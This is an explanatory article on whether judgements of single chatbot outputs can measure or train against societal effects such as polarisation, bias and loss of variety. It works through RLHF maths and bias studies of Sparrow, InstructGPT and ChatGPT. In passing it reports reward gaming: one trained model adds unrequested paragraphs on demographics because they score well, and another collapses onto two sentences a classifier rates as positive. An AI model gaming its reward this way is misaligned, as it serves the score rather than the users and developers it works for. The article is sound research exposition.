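# Can societal-scale effects such as polarisation and unfairness be evaluated from single-annotator feedback?

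## What does one annotator's judgement record, and what is a societal-scale effect?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train and test them partly on human judgement. Usually, a paid worker called an annotator reads a prompt and two or more of a model's responses, then marks the best one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train the model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it as the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals and values.

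Critics worry that a chatbot with a very large public could make supporters of rival parties more hostile to one another, serve some groups of people worse than others, or slowly narrow the range of what people write. These are societal-scale effects, meaning changes in a population that build up over many outputs, many people and time, rather than properties of any single response. Researchers disagree about how much of this an annotator's verdict on one response can capture, and the answer depends a good deal on what such a verdict contains.

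### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The model writes answer A, which argues for a rise, and answer B, which sets out the evidence on each side. The annotator picks B. The standard training formula uses only the prompt, the two answers and which one she preferred. It leaves out her reasons and any view she had of what a million readers would think of answer B.

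OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is old but unusually well documented. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the most complex later models came without full details of their training. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The data set covered some 33,000 prompts, and to save money, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each.

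The next step turns the choices into a scoring device. A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the reward r. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp is the exponential function, and the second form shows that only the difference between the two scores matters. The predicted chance that the annotator picks A is 50% if A and B have equal scores, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. Adding 100 to every score does not change these predictions. A reward therefore indicates only how a response should fare against other responses to the same prompt.

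Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means lowering the average penalty over the whole data set. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice. It is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below.

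Next, the language model is trained. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a deduction if the model strays too far from its starting point. In the standard set-up, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, one prompt and one response are a complete episode, and the response has no influence on the next prompt. Apart from the deduction, the procedure therefore maximises an average of scores that the reward model gave to individual outputs. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that Coyne also discusses, skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the same kind of annotator choices.

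### The same judgement as a test

Developers also use these judgements to check whether the training worked. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly by how often labellers preferred a model's outputs. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The researchers also asked them to rate outputs overall from 1 to 7 and to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an output denigrates a protected class. Safety testing uses a similar procedure. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) describes annotators who judge a series of outputs against given criteria, such as a content policy.

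*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that when human approval is used for both training and evaluation, failures in the two will be correlated. Annotators will probably miss the same flaws in evaluation that they could not see during training.

Because human preference data is expensive, many developers now have a language model judge responses, often using a general list of principles (a "constitution") or a more detailed scoring sheet (a "rubric"). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the basic step as s(c, x, y), the score of response y to prompt x on criterion c. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes both common forms of LLM grading. In one, the grader reads the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude, a prompt and several candidate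 responses, then picks the best response. In the other, it assigns each response a level on every item of a rubric. Some newer reward models also write a critique of a response before scoring it, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents these alongside conventional Bradley-Terry reward models.

All this changes who judges and by what standard, but usually not the unit of judgement. A principle may concern society as a whole, but the grader applies it to one prompt and its candidate responses at a time. Even a test for social harm can work this way. In *SHARP* (2026), three LLM graders score each response independently, and the method then combines the scores into a profile of the model's risks.

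### One output, one person, one moment

The phrase "single-annotator feedback" combines three limits that can occur separately. The annotator sees one output or a few alternatives, she is one person, and she judges at one moment.

An annotator who sees one output cannot see what the model tells everyone else. Casper and colleagues call some preferences, such as gender balance, "inherently distributional". A thousand annotators who all read the same response could not judge that balance any better than one could. Rankings do not help much either. An annotator who ranks nine short stories about a doctor might notice that all nine doctors are men, but she cannot record that in a ranking.

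It matters that each judgement comes from one person, because people disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so on roughly a quarter of the comparisons a different contractor would have given a different answer. They were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Since different contractors labelled different prompts, the reward model blended their preferences, with little record of where they would have disagreed. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency in one annotator. If 73 of 100 annotators choose B over A, the best-fitting scores differ by about one point, just as they would if one annotator chose B on 73 of 100 occasions. Casper and colleagues criticise current techniques for treating differences between people as noise, which lets the majority's preference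 prevail.

Whether one annotator is enough depends on what her judgement is meant to represent, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and then one well-briefed person can be enough. They may provide evidence about facts, where expertise matters, or about what a community thinks, where the designers need good judges of opinion or a representative pool. Or they may have some authority to decide how a system should behave. A lone annotator plausibly has no such authority, but a representative group might if the developer consents.

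An annotator judges a response at one moment, before anyone has acted on it or read a hundred more like it. Preferences change with time, and reward models track approval, which may differ from benefit. Ouyang and colleagues met a version of this problem with InstructGPT when they initially asked labellers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. A toxic passage does damage in a customer-service chatbot but may be useful to someone building a toxicity detector, and the labellers could not tell how the text would be used. The researchers instead asked narrower questions about the content of the text.

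The remedies that researchers propose address different limits.

| Proposed remedy | Limit it addresses | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| More varied panels of annotators, or reward models that represent several annotators separately | One person | One output, one moment |
| Bridging: favouring content that people on opposing sides both approve of | One person | One output, one moment |
| Written principles and LLM graders | None directly, though many people may help to write the principles | All three |
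| Scoring a text on items from social science | None directly; the items replace "which is better?" with a sharper question | One output, one moment |
| Fairness audits and other aggregate evaluation, which measure many outputs together | One output | Often one moment |
| Field experiments, which randomise what people encounter in ordinary use | All three, for the people and the period in the study | Longer periods, other populations |
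| Monitoring of real use | One output and one moment | Effects on people who never use the system |

Replacing one contractor with a panel of 500 citizens can therefore make the feedback much more representative, but it doesn't fix the problem that nobody saw the other outputs.

### Harm in one text and harm in the pattern

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022) distinguishes instance harms from distributional harms. An instance harm is a single output or interaction that is harmful by itself, such as a slur. A distributional harm consists of outputs that are harmful in aggregate. In the paper's example, the phrase "he was a doctor" is unobjectionable in one story, but if a model makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context doesn't specify a gender, the pattern could be harmful.

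Harms visible in a single output and harms that appear only across many outputs need different measurements. A developer can count the outputs that contain slurs and try to reduce the number. If a model usually calls doctors "he", no single output is offensive, so the developer has to compare how often it uses "he" and "she". Descriptions of different groups can likewise be compared for their average warmth. Some stereotypes cause both kinds of harm. A test that compares the probability of a stereotype with that of its opposite treats the harm as a matter of proportion, but some stereotypes are bad enough that a model should not produce them at all.

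There are also different kinds of unfairness. Representational harm occurs when a text portrays someone in a negative, stereotypical or demeaning way because of their identity. It can be an instance harm, like the slur, or a distributional one, like the doctors. It can also be less overt. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that assumes a family always consists of a father, a mother and a child, and so excludes other families. Allocational harm is the inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities or services, such as loans or jobs. Unequal performance, which Rauh and colleagues discuss as "capability fairness", means that a system works less well for some groups, or on questions about them, without a justification for the difference.

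Unequal allocation and performance are hard to see in one output because they are differences between groups. Suppose a model that screens job applications recommends 60% of one group for interview, but only 45% of equally qualified people from another. The group gap, the difference between the two averages, is 15 percentage points. No single recommendation shows this gap, and an annotator who reads one rejection letter may find it polite and well argued. Similarly, one wrong answer doesn't show whether the model makes more errors for some groups than for others.

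Most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that Rauh and colleagues classified in 2022 already looked for patterns across outputs. Thirteen of the 17 dealt with distributional harms and only four with instance harms. None directly measured how resources or opportunities were shared out. Even a good test of a model's text does not measure that text's effects on society. A benchmark can establish whether an output endorses a conspiracy theory. It may also approximate whether conspiracy theories from language models undermine democracy, but Rauh and colleagues insist that it does not measure this.

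### Polarisation as a number

Polarisation is a state of people, and political scientists distinguish two kinds. Ideological polarisation is the distance between people's positions on issues. It grows when opinions move towards opposite ends or when the average views of two parties drift apart. An average over the whole population can hide it. If half a population sits at 4 and half at 6 on a ten-point scale, and the halves move to 2 and 8, the overall mean is still 5 but the distance has tripled. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side, and it can rise while opinions on policy stay the same.

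Surveys often measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party, or its supporters, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Someone who rates her own side 80 and the other side 20 has a gap of 60, and the average gap in a sample estimates the level in the population. Some studies use only the rating of the other side, so a fall in the average from 30 to 27 counts as a three-point rise in hostility. The scale is crude because one person's 40 may be another's 55, though this matters less when researchers compare the averages of large groups formed at random.

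An annotator might correctly call a response to the minimum-wage question one-sided or contemptuous. But her judgement doesn't record how warmly readers feel towards anyone, before or after reading the response. A contemptuous response might harden readers' attitudes, or it might put them off the side it favours.

The first question for any property is whether a person or an LLM grader can judge it from one output. If not, the next question is whether it can be judged by combining many judgements of single outputs, and what other information that would require.

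## Which societal properties can be recovered from scores on single outputs?

Analysts can recover many societal properties from judgements of single outputs if each judgement records the relevant fact and they analyse the judgements together. Training for these properties is harder because each output is scored separately, while the right score can depend on all the other outputs.

### Rates and gaps between groups

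A rate is the easiest case. To find out how often a chatbot uses slurs, an annotator gives each output a score s of 1 if it contains a slur and 0 if it does not. The rate is the average of the n scores:

rate = (s₁ + s₂ + ... + sₙ) / n

Three slurs in 1,000 outputs is a rate of 0.3%, even if a different annotator reads each output. The same calculation works for a distributional harm, such as stories that disproportionately portray doctors as men. The annotator marks each story 1 if the doctor is a man and 0 otherwise, without having to decide whether the story is harmful.

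This requires a label with a fixed meaning, but RLHF mostly collects comparisons. When an annotator picks the better of two responses, that choice doesn't record whether both contained a slur. An analyst can't recover how often responses contain slurs from the reward model either, because its scores only compare responses to the same prompt. Scores for different prompts have no common zero, so averaging them doesn't give a rate.

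A group gap is the difference between two groups' average scores, so scores on single outputs are enough to measure it if each record also includes the group. Suppose a model recommends 60% of one group of job applicants for interview and 45% of another. If the groups are equally large and nobody recorded who belonged to which, the analyst sees only that the model recommended 52.5% of applicants. That figure is compatible with 60% and 45%, with no gap, and with 100% and 5%. Collecting more records without the group would not narrow the range of possible gaps.

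Collecting more records does not correct annotator bias either. Suppose a model produces toxic text in 10% of its replies to each of two groups, and annotators catch all of it. But they wrongly flag 2% of the harmless replies to the first group and 8% of the harmless replies to the second, perhaps because the second group's dialect is unfamiliar to them. The measured rates are 11.8% and 17.2%, and the entire 5.4-point gap comes from the annotators' errors.

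### Spread and variety

Some properties are not averages of any score on one item. If 100 people all sit at 50 on an opinion scale from 0 to 100, and then half move to 60 and half to 40, the mean stays at 50. But the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) rises from 0 to 100.

No score given to each person separately can have an average that always equals the variance of people's positions. Suppose such a score s existed. If everyone is at 40, the variance is 0, so s(40) must be 0. If everyone is at 60, the variance is again 0, so s(60) must also be 0. If half the population is at 40 and half at 60, the average score is therefore 0, but the variance is 100.

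Pairs solve the problem. Let X and X′ be the positions of two people drawn independently from the same population, and let E stand for the average over many draws:

Var(X) = ½E[(X − X′)²]

Expanding (X − X′)² and taking the expectation gives E[X²] − 2E[XX′] + E[X′²]. The draws are independent, so E[XX′] equals (E[X])², and the total is 2E[X²] − 2(E[X])², which is twice the variance. In the divided population, half of all pairs differ by 0 and half by 20, so the average squared difference is 200 and the variance is 100.

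*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) gives a general theory of which properties a loss function can "elicit". A loss function sets a penalty for reporting the number r when the observation turns out to be y, and it elicits a property if the average penalty is lowest when r equals that property. Squared error, for example, elicits the mean. No loss function on single observations elicits the variance. The populations at 40 and 60 both have variance 0, so reporting 0 would have to minimise the average penalty in each. It would then also minimise the average penalty in any mixture of the two, where the variance is not 0. With two observations at a time, the squared distance between r and ½(y₁ − y₂)² elicits the variance.

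The theorem concerns only a single reported number, so an analyst who keeps two averages, one of X and one of X², can still get the variance by subtracting the square of the first from the second. In the example the average of X² is 2,600, so the variance is 2,600 − 50² = 100. Each person can answer a survey alone, and each annotator can judge one item alone, as long as the responses are analysed together.

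Variety works in much the same way. One measure of it is the chance that two outputs drawn at random fall into the same category, which is the sum of the squared shares. If a model spreads its stories evenly over ten plots, the chance of a match is 10%. If it uses one plot 91% of the time and the other nine 1% each, the chance is about 83%. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues prove that a method limited to single observations cannot take a short cut to this number: it has to estimate what amounts to the whole distribution, one share after another. With two observations at a time, it needs only one number, the average of "same" and "different". (The chance that three outputs all match takes three observations at a time, and so on.)

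If a chatbot tester has a list of categories, such as ten possible plots, annotators can label stories one at a time. The tester can then square each plot's share of the stories and add the squares to estimate how often two stories have the same plot. When no such list exists, it may be easier to show an annotator two stories and ask whether they have the same plot.

Many data sets contain only one observation per case. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from a single contractor, so nobody can use them to calculate how much contractors would have disagreed about a particular prompt. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues suggest pairing observations from neighbouring cases, assuming that neighbours behave alike, and *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) develops the theory of fitting models this way. In the 2017 simulation, the mean followed a wave while the variance stayed constant. Straight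 lines fitted to the two averages estimated the variance poorly, but a straight line fitted to neighbouring pairs estimated it much better once there was enough data.

Polarisation can therefore be calculated from individual scores, but those scores have to describe people. Average coldness towards the other party is an average of single survey answers, the distance between two parties' positions is a group gap, and the spread of opinion is a variance. If annotators instead rate the political slant of 1,000 chatbot answers, the variance of their ratings measures the spread of the answers. A chatbot that gives everyone the same moderate reply would score zero, even if its readers became more polarised. Even good survey data doesn't establish that the chatbot caused a change, especially under interference, where one person's use of it alters another person's opinions.

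### How many outputs does it take?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model makes doctors male more than half the time. To tell a true share p₁ from a benchmark p₀, the usual approximation for the number of outputs is:

n = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the share really is p₀, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a share of p₁. To distinguish a share of 52% from 50%, the developer needs about 4,900 outputs, because the numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.0004. Comparing two groups takes more outputs, because chance affects both averages.

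| What the developer wants to tell apart | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| A 60% share from 50% | about 190 |
| A 55% share from 50% | about 780 |
| A 52% share from 50% | about 4,900 |
| A 51% share from 50% | about 19,600 |
| Rates of 60% and 45% in two groups | about 170 per group |
| Rates of 52% and 50% in two groups | about 9,800 per group |
| Rates of 0.2% and 0.1% in two groups | about 23,500 per group |

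Halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed to detect it. An attentive annotator who reads a hundred stories about a doctor will probably notice if 80 of the doctors are men. She could not tell a true share of 52% from an even split, because chance alone commonly moves the count by five either way in a sample of that size.

Rare harms also take many outputs to detect. If a model produces a certain slur once in 10,000 outputs, a tester must read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. All these calculations assume that the outputs are independent and come from the range of prompts that matters. Five thousand answers to one prompt give a precise estimate for that prompt but little information about others.

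### When the scores train the model

An analyst can calculate aggregate statistics once all the scores are in, but a training procedure has to raise or lower the probability of particular outputs using the scores those outputs received.

The deduction for straying too far from the starting model is usually a KL penalty. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives response y to some prompt, and π(y) for the trained model's probability. The KL divergence between them is the sum of π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over all possible responses, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Training maximises

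(average reward) − β × (KL divergence)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible π, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise this total. That holds only if r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every response, and rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

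Suppose a starting model writes 80% of its biographies about men, and perfectly fair annotators like good biographies of women exactly as much as good biographies of men. The rewards are then equal, so training multiplies both shares by the same factor, and the trained model still writes 80% about men. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that training with a KL penalty preserves the starting proportions among outputs that earn the same best reward.

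To reach parity, biographies of women need a bonus b such that 0.2 × exp(b/β) = 0.8, so b = β ln 4, or about 1.39β. If the starting model had written 60% about men instead of 80%, the bonus would be only β ln 1.5, or about 0.41β. Giving this second model the first model's bonus would result in 73% women. The right score for the same biography therefore depends on what else the model writes, which an annotator who reads only one biography cannot know. A developer could measure the share of biographies about women and tell her, but might as well use that measurement to set the bonus directly.

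The formula also shows how training can magnify a mild preference. Suppose annotators choose style A over style B 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is then 0.2 higher than B's. If the starting model uses both styles equally and β = 1, the trained model would use A 55% of the time, matching the annotators. With β = 0.1, the same difference in reward multiplies the odds of A by exp(2), so the model would use A 88% of the time. With no penalty, it would always use A. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency to concentrate on a few outcomes to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts this tendency and needs careful tuning.

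Training can also open gaps between groups of people. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to train a model on pairs of prompts that differ in the demographic group they name. GRPO draws a batch of responses to one prompt, scores each, and subtracts the batch's average from each score. The model learned to write differently for different groups because the reward model preferred certain responses only when the prompt named a certain group. Subtracting the average could not prevent this, since it removes only what all responses to the same prompt have in common. The researchers also tried averaging each response's reward over both prompts. Stereotypes and differences in tone declined, but the model began to add whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary on demographics, probably because these scored well under either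 prompt.

### Working out the bonus from the total

If the right bonus depends on the total, one can start from the total and calculate the bonus. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) did this in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, before RLHF became standard for chatbots. They distinguish two kinds of constraint on a model. A pointwise constraint applies to every output, such as a requirement that each text be about sport. A distributional constraint applies to the collection, such as a requirement that half the texts mention a woman. Both kinds set the average of a function φ(y), which is 1 if text y has the feature and 0 if not. The average must be 1 for a pointwise constraint and 0.5 in the example about women. Only a pointwise constraint translates directly into a reward, which is φ itself.

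Many models could satisfy a distributional constraint, so Khalifa and colleagues look for the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence. It turns out to have a familiar shape:

p(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(λφ(y))

This is the formula from the last section with λφ(y) in place of r(y)/β. The algorithm sets λ from the target share, so nobody judges how much a biography of a woman is worth. It draws a large sample from the starting model, gives each text the weight exp(λφ(y)), and adjusts λ until the weighted share reaches the target. In a sample of 1,000 biographies with 74 about women, each of those 74 must count about 12.5 times as much as each of the other 926 for the two groups to balance, so λ is ln 12.5, or about 2.5.

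A second algorithm is needed because the formula only gives each text a relative weight, while a language model has to write texts from beginning to end. This algorithm draws texts and trains the new model to imitate them in proportion to their weights. It periodically switches to drawing from the new model once that model is closer to the target.

The starting model, a version of GPT-2 tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4% of the time. After training for a target of 50%, it reached about 36% (the paper gives both 35.6% and 36.7%). In another run, the targets were 40% scientists, 40% artists, 10% business and 10% sport. Scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20% and artists from about 10% to 32%, while business and sport ended within two points of their targets. With targets of 100% scientists and 50% women, the model produced 75% scientists and 29% women. So the first algorithm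 can specify the balance exactly, but the second only partly achieves it and falls furthest short on rare categories.

They also compared their method with an ordinary reward plus a KL penalty on pointwise tasks, such as writing very positive text. Of 10,000 samples from the model trained with the ordinary reward and KL penalty, nearly 8,000 were one of two sentences, both about supporting or following a news outlet. A classifier labelled both sentences as very positive, and an annotator shown either one would have had little reason to object.

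In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) studied the same problem in children's stories written by Gemma-2-9B, a more capable model. Only 18% of its stories about a lawyer had a female lawyer. Prompting the model to choose men and women with equal probability helped, but left a substantial imbalance. One of their two methods works much like that of Khalifa and colleagues. The other penalises the squared distance between the model's share and the target. It cut the imbalance to less than a third of what the older method left, but also moved the model further from its starting point.

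Of the six professions left out of training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced. A developer who fixes the total for a list of professions therefore can't assume that other professions will also become more balanced, and has to measure them separately.

### Rewards for sets of outputs

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly built this idea into GRPO, which already draws a batch of responses to each prompt. Suppose a batch of ten biographies has eight of men and two of women, and the target is half and half. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that GRPO learns nothing if the batch is scored as a whole and all ten biographies get that score, because GRPO subtracts the batch's average from each score, which leaves ten zeros.

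One approach is to compare sets of outputs with each other. *Poly-EPO* (2026) gives every output in a set the same reward, minus a baseline for sets, so all members of a good set are rewarded together. Arabi and colleagues tested a similar scheme, with 256 outputs divided into four subgroups, and on their main training tasks the typical error was the same after training as before. This suggests that such schemes may struggle to match exact shares, at least in a model as small as theirs (1.5 billion parameters). The result is only weak evidence about *Poly-EPO*, which is designed for exploration in reasoning problems, where a set that does well by chance may be worth imitating as a whole.

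The other answer is to give each output its own credit, computed from the counts. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, compare several formulas, of which the simplest is

reward = target share of the output's category − its current share in the batch

Each biography of a woman in the batch of ten earns 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, and each biography of a man earns 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. At five and five, all the rewards are zero, so they no longer favour either group. Arabi and colleagues refine this by leaving an output out of its own count, which removes a slight push towards fewer categories. A grader still labels one output at a time, and the only step that uses the whole batch is counting the labels.

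Tallies from small batches are noisy. Kulkarni and colleagues drew 16 responses at a time in their main experiments, and about one in five batches from a perfectly balanced model would split 11 to 5 or worse by chance. Training averages out this noise over many batches, but rare categories remain a problem. If none of the 16 responses falls into a category, no reward can restore it.

The tests used languages rather than demographic groups. The model solved mathematics problems and could write its solutions in any of five languages, starting from a nearly even mix. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model drifted towards Chinese on one set of problems and Spanish on another. Its accuracy varied by language, so the rewards were not quite equal and the proof that equal rewards preserve the mix did not apply. Adding the tally kept the mix close to the target. Across the mathematics and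 programming tests, accuracy was between 1.2 and 8.5 percentage points lower with the tally than with rewards for correctness alone.

Arabi and colleagues got encouraging results on a task closer to public opinion. They gave the model the distribution of answers to a survey question in some country and asked for one answer drawn from it. Training removed at least 80% of the avoidable error on test questions of the kinds the model had practised, and 61% to 72% on an unfamiliar task about the book preferences of demographic groups. In all of these tasks the answer comes from a short list, whereas with free text someone must first decide which answers count as the same.

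Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, train a model to sort responses by meaning and combine the resulting diversity measure with a quality reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the results of such diversity bonuses depend heavily on the chosen measure, and that the bonuses can rank weaker models in the wrong order. It recommends training against a range of plausible rewards instead, which makes variety a sensible response to not knowing which reward is right.

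*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) rewards sets of images for covering categories of perceived race and gender. It takes the best-scoring image in a set for each category, adds up these scores, and divides the credit among the images. A set of seven men and one woman covers both genders as fully as a set with four of each, so only sets in which a category is missing or poorly represented create pressure towards even shares.

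*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) takes the most direct approach. It has the model put several different answers in one response, where an annotator could see the variety, and rewards the number of correct ones. This suits questions with several valid answers better than requests for one story.

Every method that matches shares needs someone to choose the target. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains for two gender balances, one taken from census figures for each occupation and one with equal shares in every occupation. For the lawyers in Gemma's stories, 18% women is too low by either standard. But the American Bar Association's figure for 2024 was 41% women, so a model that wrote 45% would be slightly too high compared with the real share and too low compared with an equal one.

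## What happened to bias and variety when models were trained on single-output judgements?

Training on single-output judgements made bias worse on some measures and much better on others. The best evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after training, though the models are now old. Research on variety is more recent but mostly examines finished models, so it is weaker evidence of the training's effects.

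### Rules for one dialogue at a time

In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran an early and unusually direct test with Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions and could search the web. The baseline in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) was the language model Chinchilla with a hand-written prompt that demonstrated good behaviour in a conversation. The researchers then wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, including rules against making threats, offering financial advice and using stereotypes.

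Annotators did two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished dialogue and picked the best of several possible next turns. In the other, they tried to talk the model into breaking one specified rule, then judged whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgement and used both to train Sparrow. Narrow rules made the judgements more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators' agreement was 0.53 when deciding whether a dialogue broke any of the specific harm rules, but 0.37 when deciding whether it was harmful in general.

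The training worked for most rules. When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations, far less often than the baseline. But it did not improve on the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. To protect the annotators' wellbeing, Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules. Many of the people who picked the best response had also never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly chosen responses that broke them.

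The researchers expected their rules to miss distributional harms, such as a model rarely mentioning women when users ask about notable scientists, so they ran separate bias tests before and after reinforcement learning.

Winogender tests whether a model can work out who a pronoun refers to. In a sentence like "The mechanic told the customer that she had fixed the car", "she" has to be the mechanic, but a model that relies on stereotypes may choose the customer. Another test, BBQ, pairs a short scene about people from different groups with a question about them. Some of its questions are ambiguous. For example, the scene might mention a grandfather and his grandson in a phone shop, and the question might be which of them struggled with an app. The right answer is "I don't know", because the scene doesn't include that information.

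The bias score counts the answers that fit a stereotype (R, for reinforcing) and the answers that go against it (C, for challenging):

s = 2 × R / (R + C) − 1

A score s of 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype, 0 means an even balance, and −1 means that every answer goes against it. If the correct answer fits the stereotype in half of a test's questions and goes against it in the other half, and the model answers them all, s is also the model's accuracy on the first half minus its accuracy on the second. Sparrow's Winogender score rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10, so its advantage on questions with a stereotypical answer grew from 6 to 10 percentage points. On the harder questions of a similar test, Winobias, the advantage was about 36 points both before and after training.

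For ambiguous BBQ questions, the researchers multiplied s by the share of questions the model answered with something other than "I don't know", because biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent. The resulting score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on average and in 10 of the 11 categories, with larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance.

Glaese and colleagues attribute much of this to fewer abstentions. On ambiguous questions, the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 65%, so it guessed 35% of the time instead of 13%. Out of 1,000 such questions, the baseline would guess on 130, and a score of 0.05 means about 90 of these guesses fit the stereotype and 40 go against it. Sparrow would guess on 350, with about 225 that fit and 125 that don't. On these rounded averages, the share of guesses that fit the stereotype fell slightly, from 69% to 64%. But Sparrow guessed much more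 often, and most of the baseline's guesses already fit the stereotype.

Annotators who are asked to pick the best response probably prefer a definite answer over "I don't know", and Sparrow's rules also included answering users' questions. An annotator can't tell from one answer that the guesses lean towards stereotypes, but she can see that a guess has no basis if she reads the scene carefully. So single-output judgements could have lowered this score if annotators had rewarded the model for saying that the scene didn't contain the answer.

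Sparrow is therefore good evidence that bias does not automatically fall when annotators approve of a model's responses, but it doesn't prove that their judgements are useless against bias. It also can't show how an effective rule against stereotypes would affect aggregate bias, since its rule failed even in single dialogues. The BBQ test was somewhat artificial too, because the baseline abstained on every question when asked in the ordinary way, so the researchers first had to show it five worked examples.

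Sparrow was also tested on whether it answered factual questions equally well about people of different genders, countries and occupations. Web search affected the results more than the training did. On the largest data set, search improved accuracy for every group, but across the tests it introduced some statistical links between group and accuracy and removed others. Accuracy can therefore improve for every group while a new gap opens between groups.

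### More certain, but not less biased

OpenAI had published similar results for InstructGPT a few months earlier. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. An annotator can recognise toxic text in a single output, but the training seems to have taught the model to follow instructions about toxicity rather than to avoid toxic text.

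To measure bias, Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences from Winogender and from CrowS-Pairs, another test for stereotypes. If the model gives one sentence in a pair the relative probability p, the score is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even split gives the maximum of 1 bit, which counts as unbiased, and a 90% to 10% split gives about 0.47 bits. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on this measure. It did worse when told to be respectful, although the same instruction improved its results on toxicity.

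However, entropy doesn't measure the direction of a bias. A model that gives 90% to the sentence that contradicts a stereotype gets the same score as one that gives 90% to the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias and suggested that the instructed models had become more certain of their outputs, whether or not these were stereotypical. The result is weak evidence of increased prejudice, but it shows that training models to please annotators didn't produce the even probabilities that score best on this test.

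### A later comparison with the opposite result

Two years later, OpenAI found a large improvement. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. They gave a model the same request under a typically male and a typically female name, and an LLM grader judged whether the difference between the two responses matched a harmful gender stereotype. Because some differences arise by chance, they subtracted the rate at which the responses matched the stereotype with the genders reversed.

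The study compared earlier and final versions of four models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. Both versions had learned from examples of good responses, but the earlier ones had not gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison covered 19 of the study's 66 tasks, chosen because they showed bias and came from different areas of use. Stereotypes were less frequent in the final versions in all 19 tasks. They were roughly 3 to 12 times less frequent overall, and the final rate was 21% of the earlier one based on the best-fitting line.

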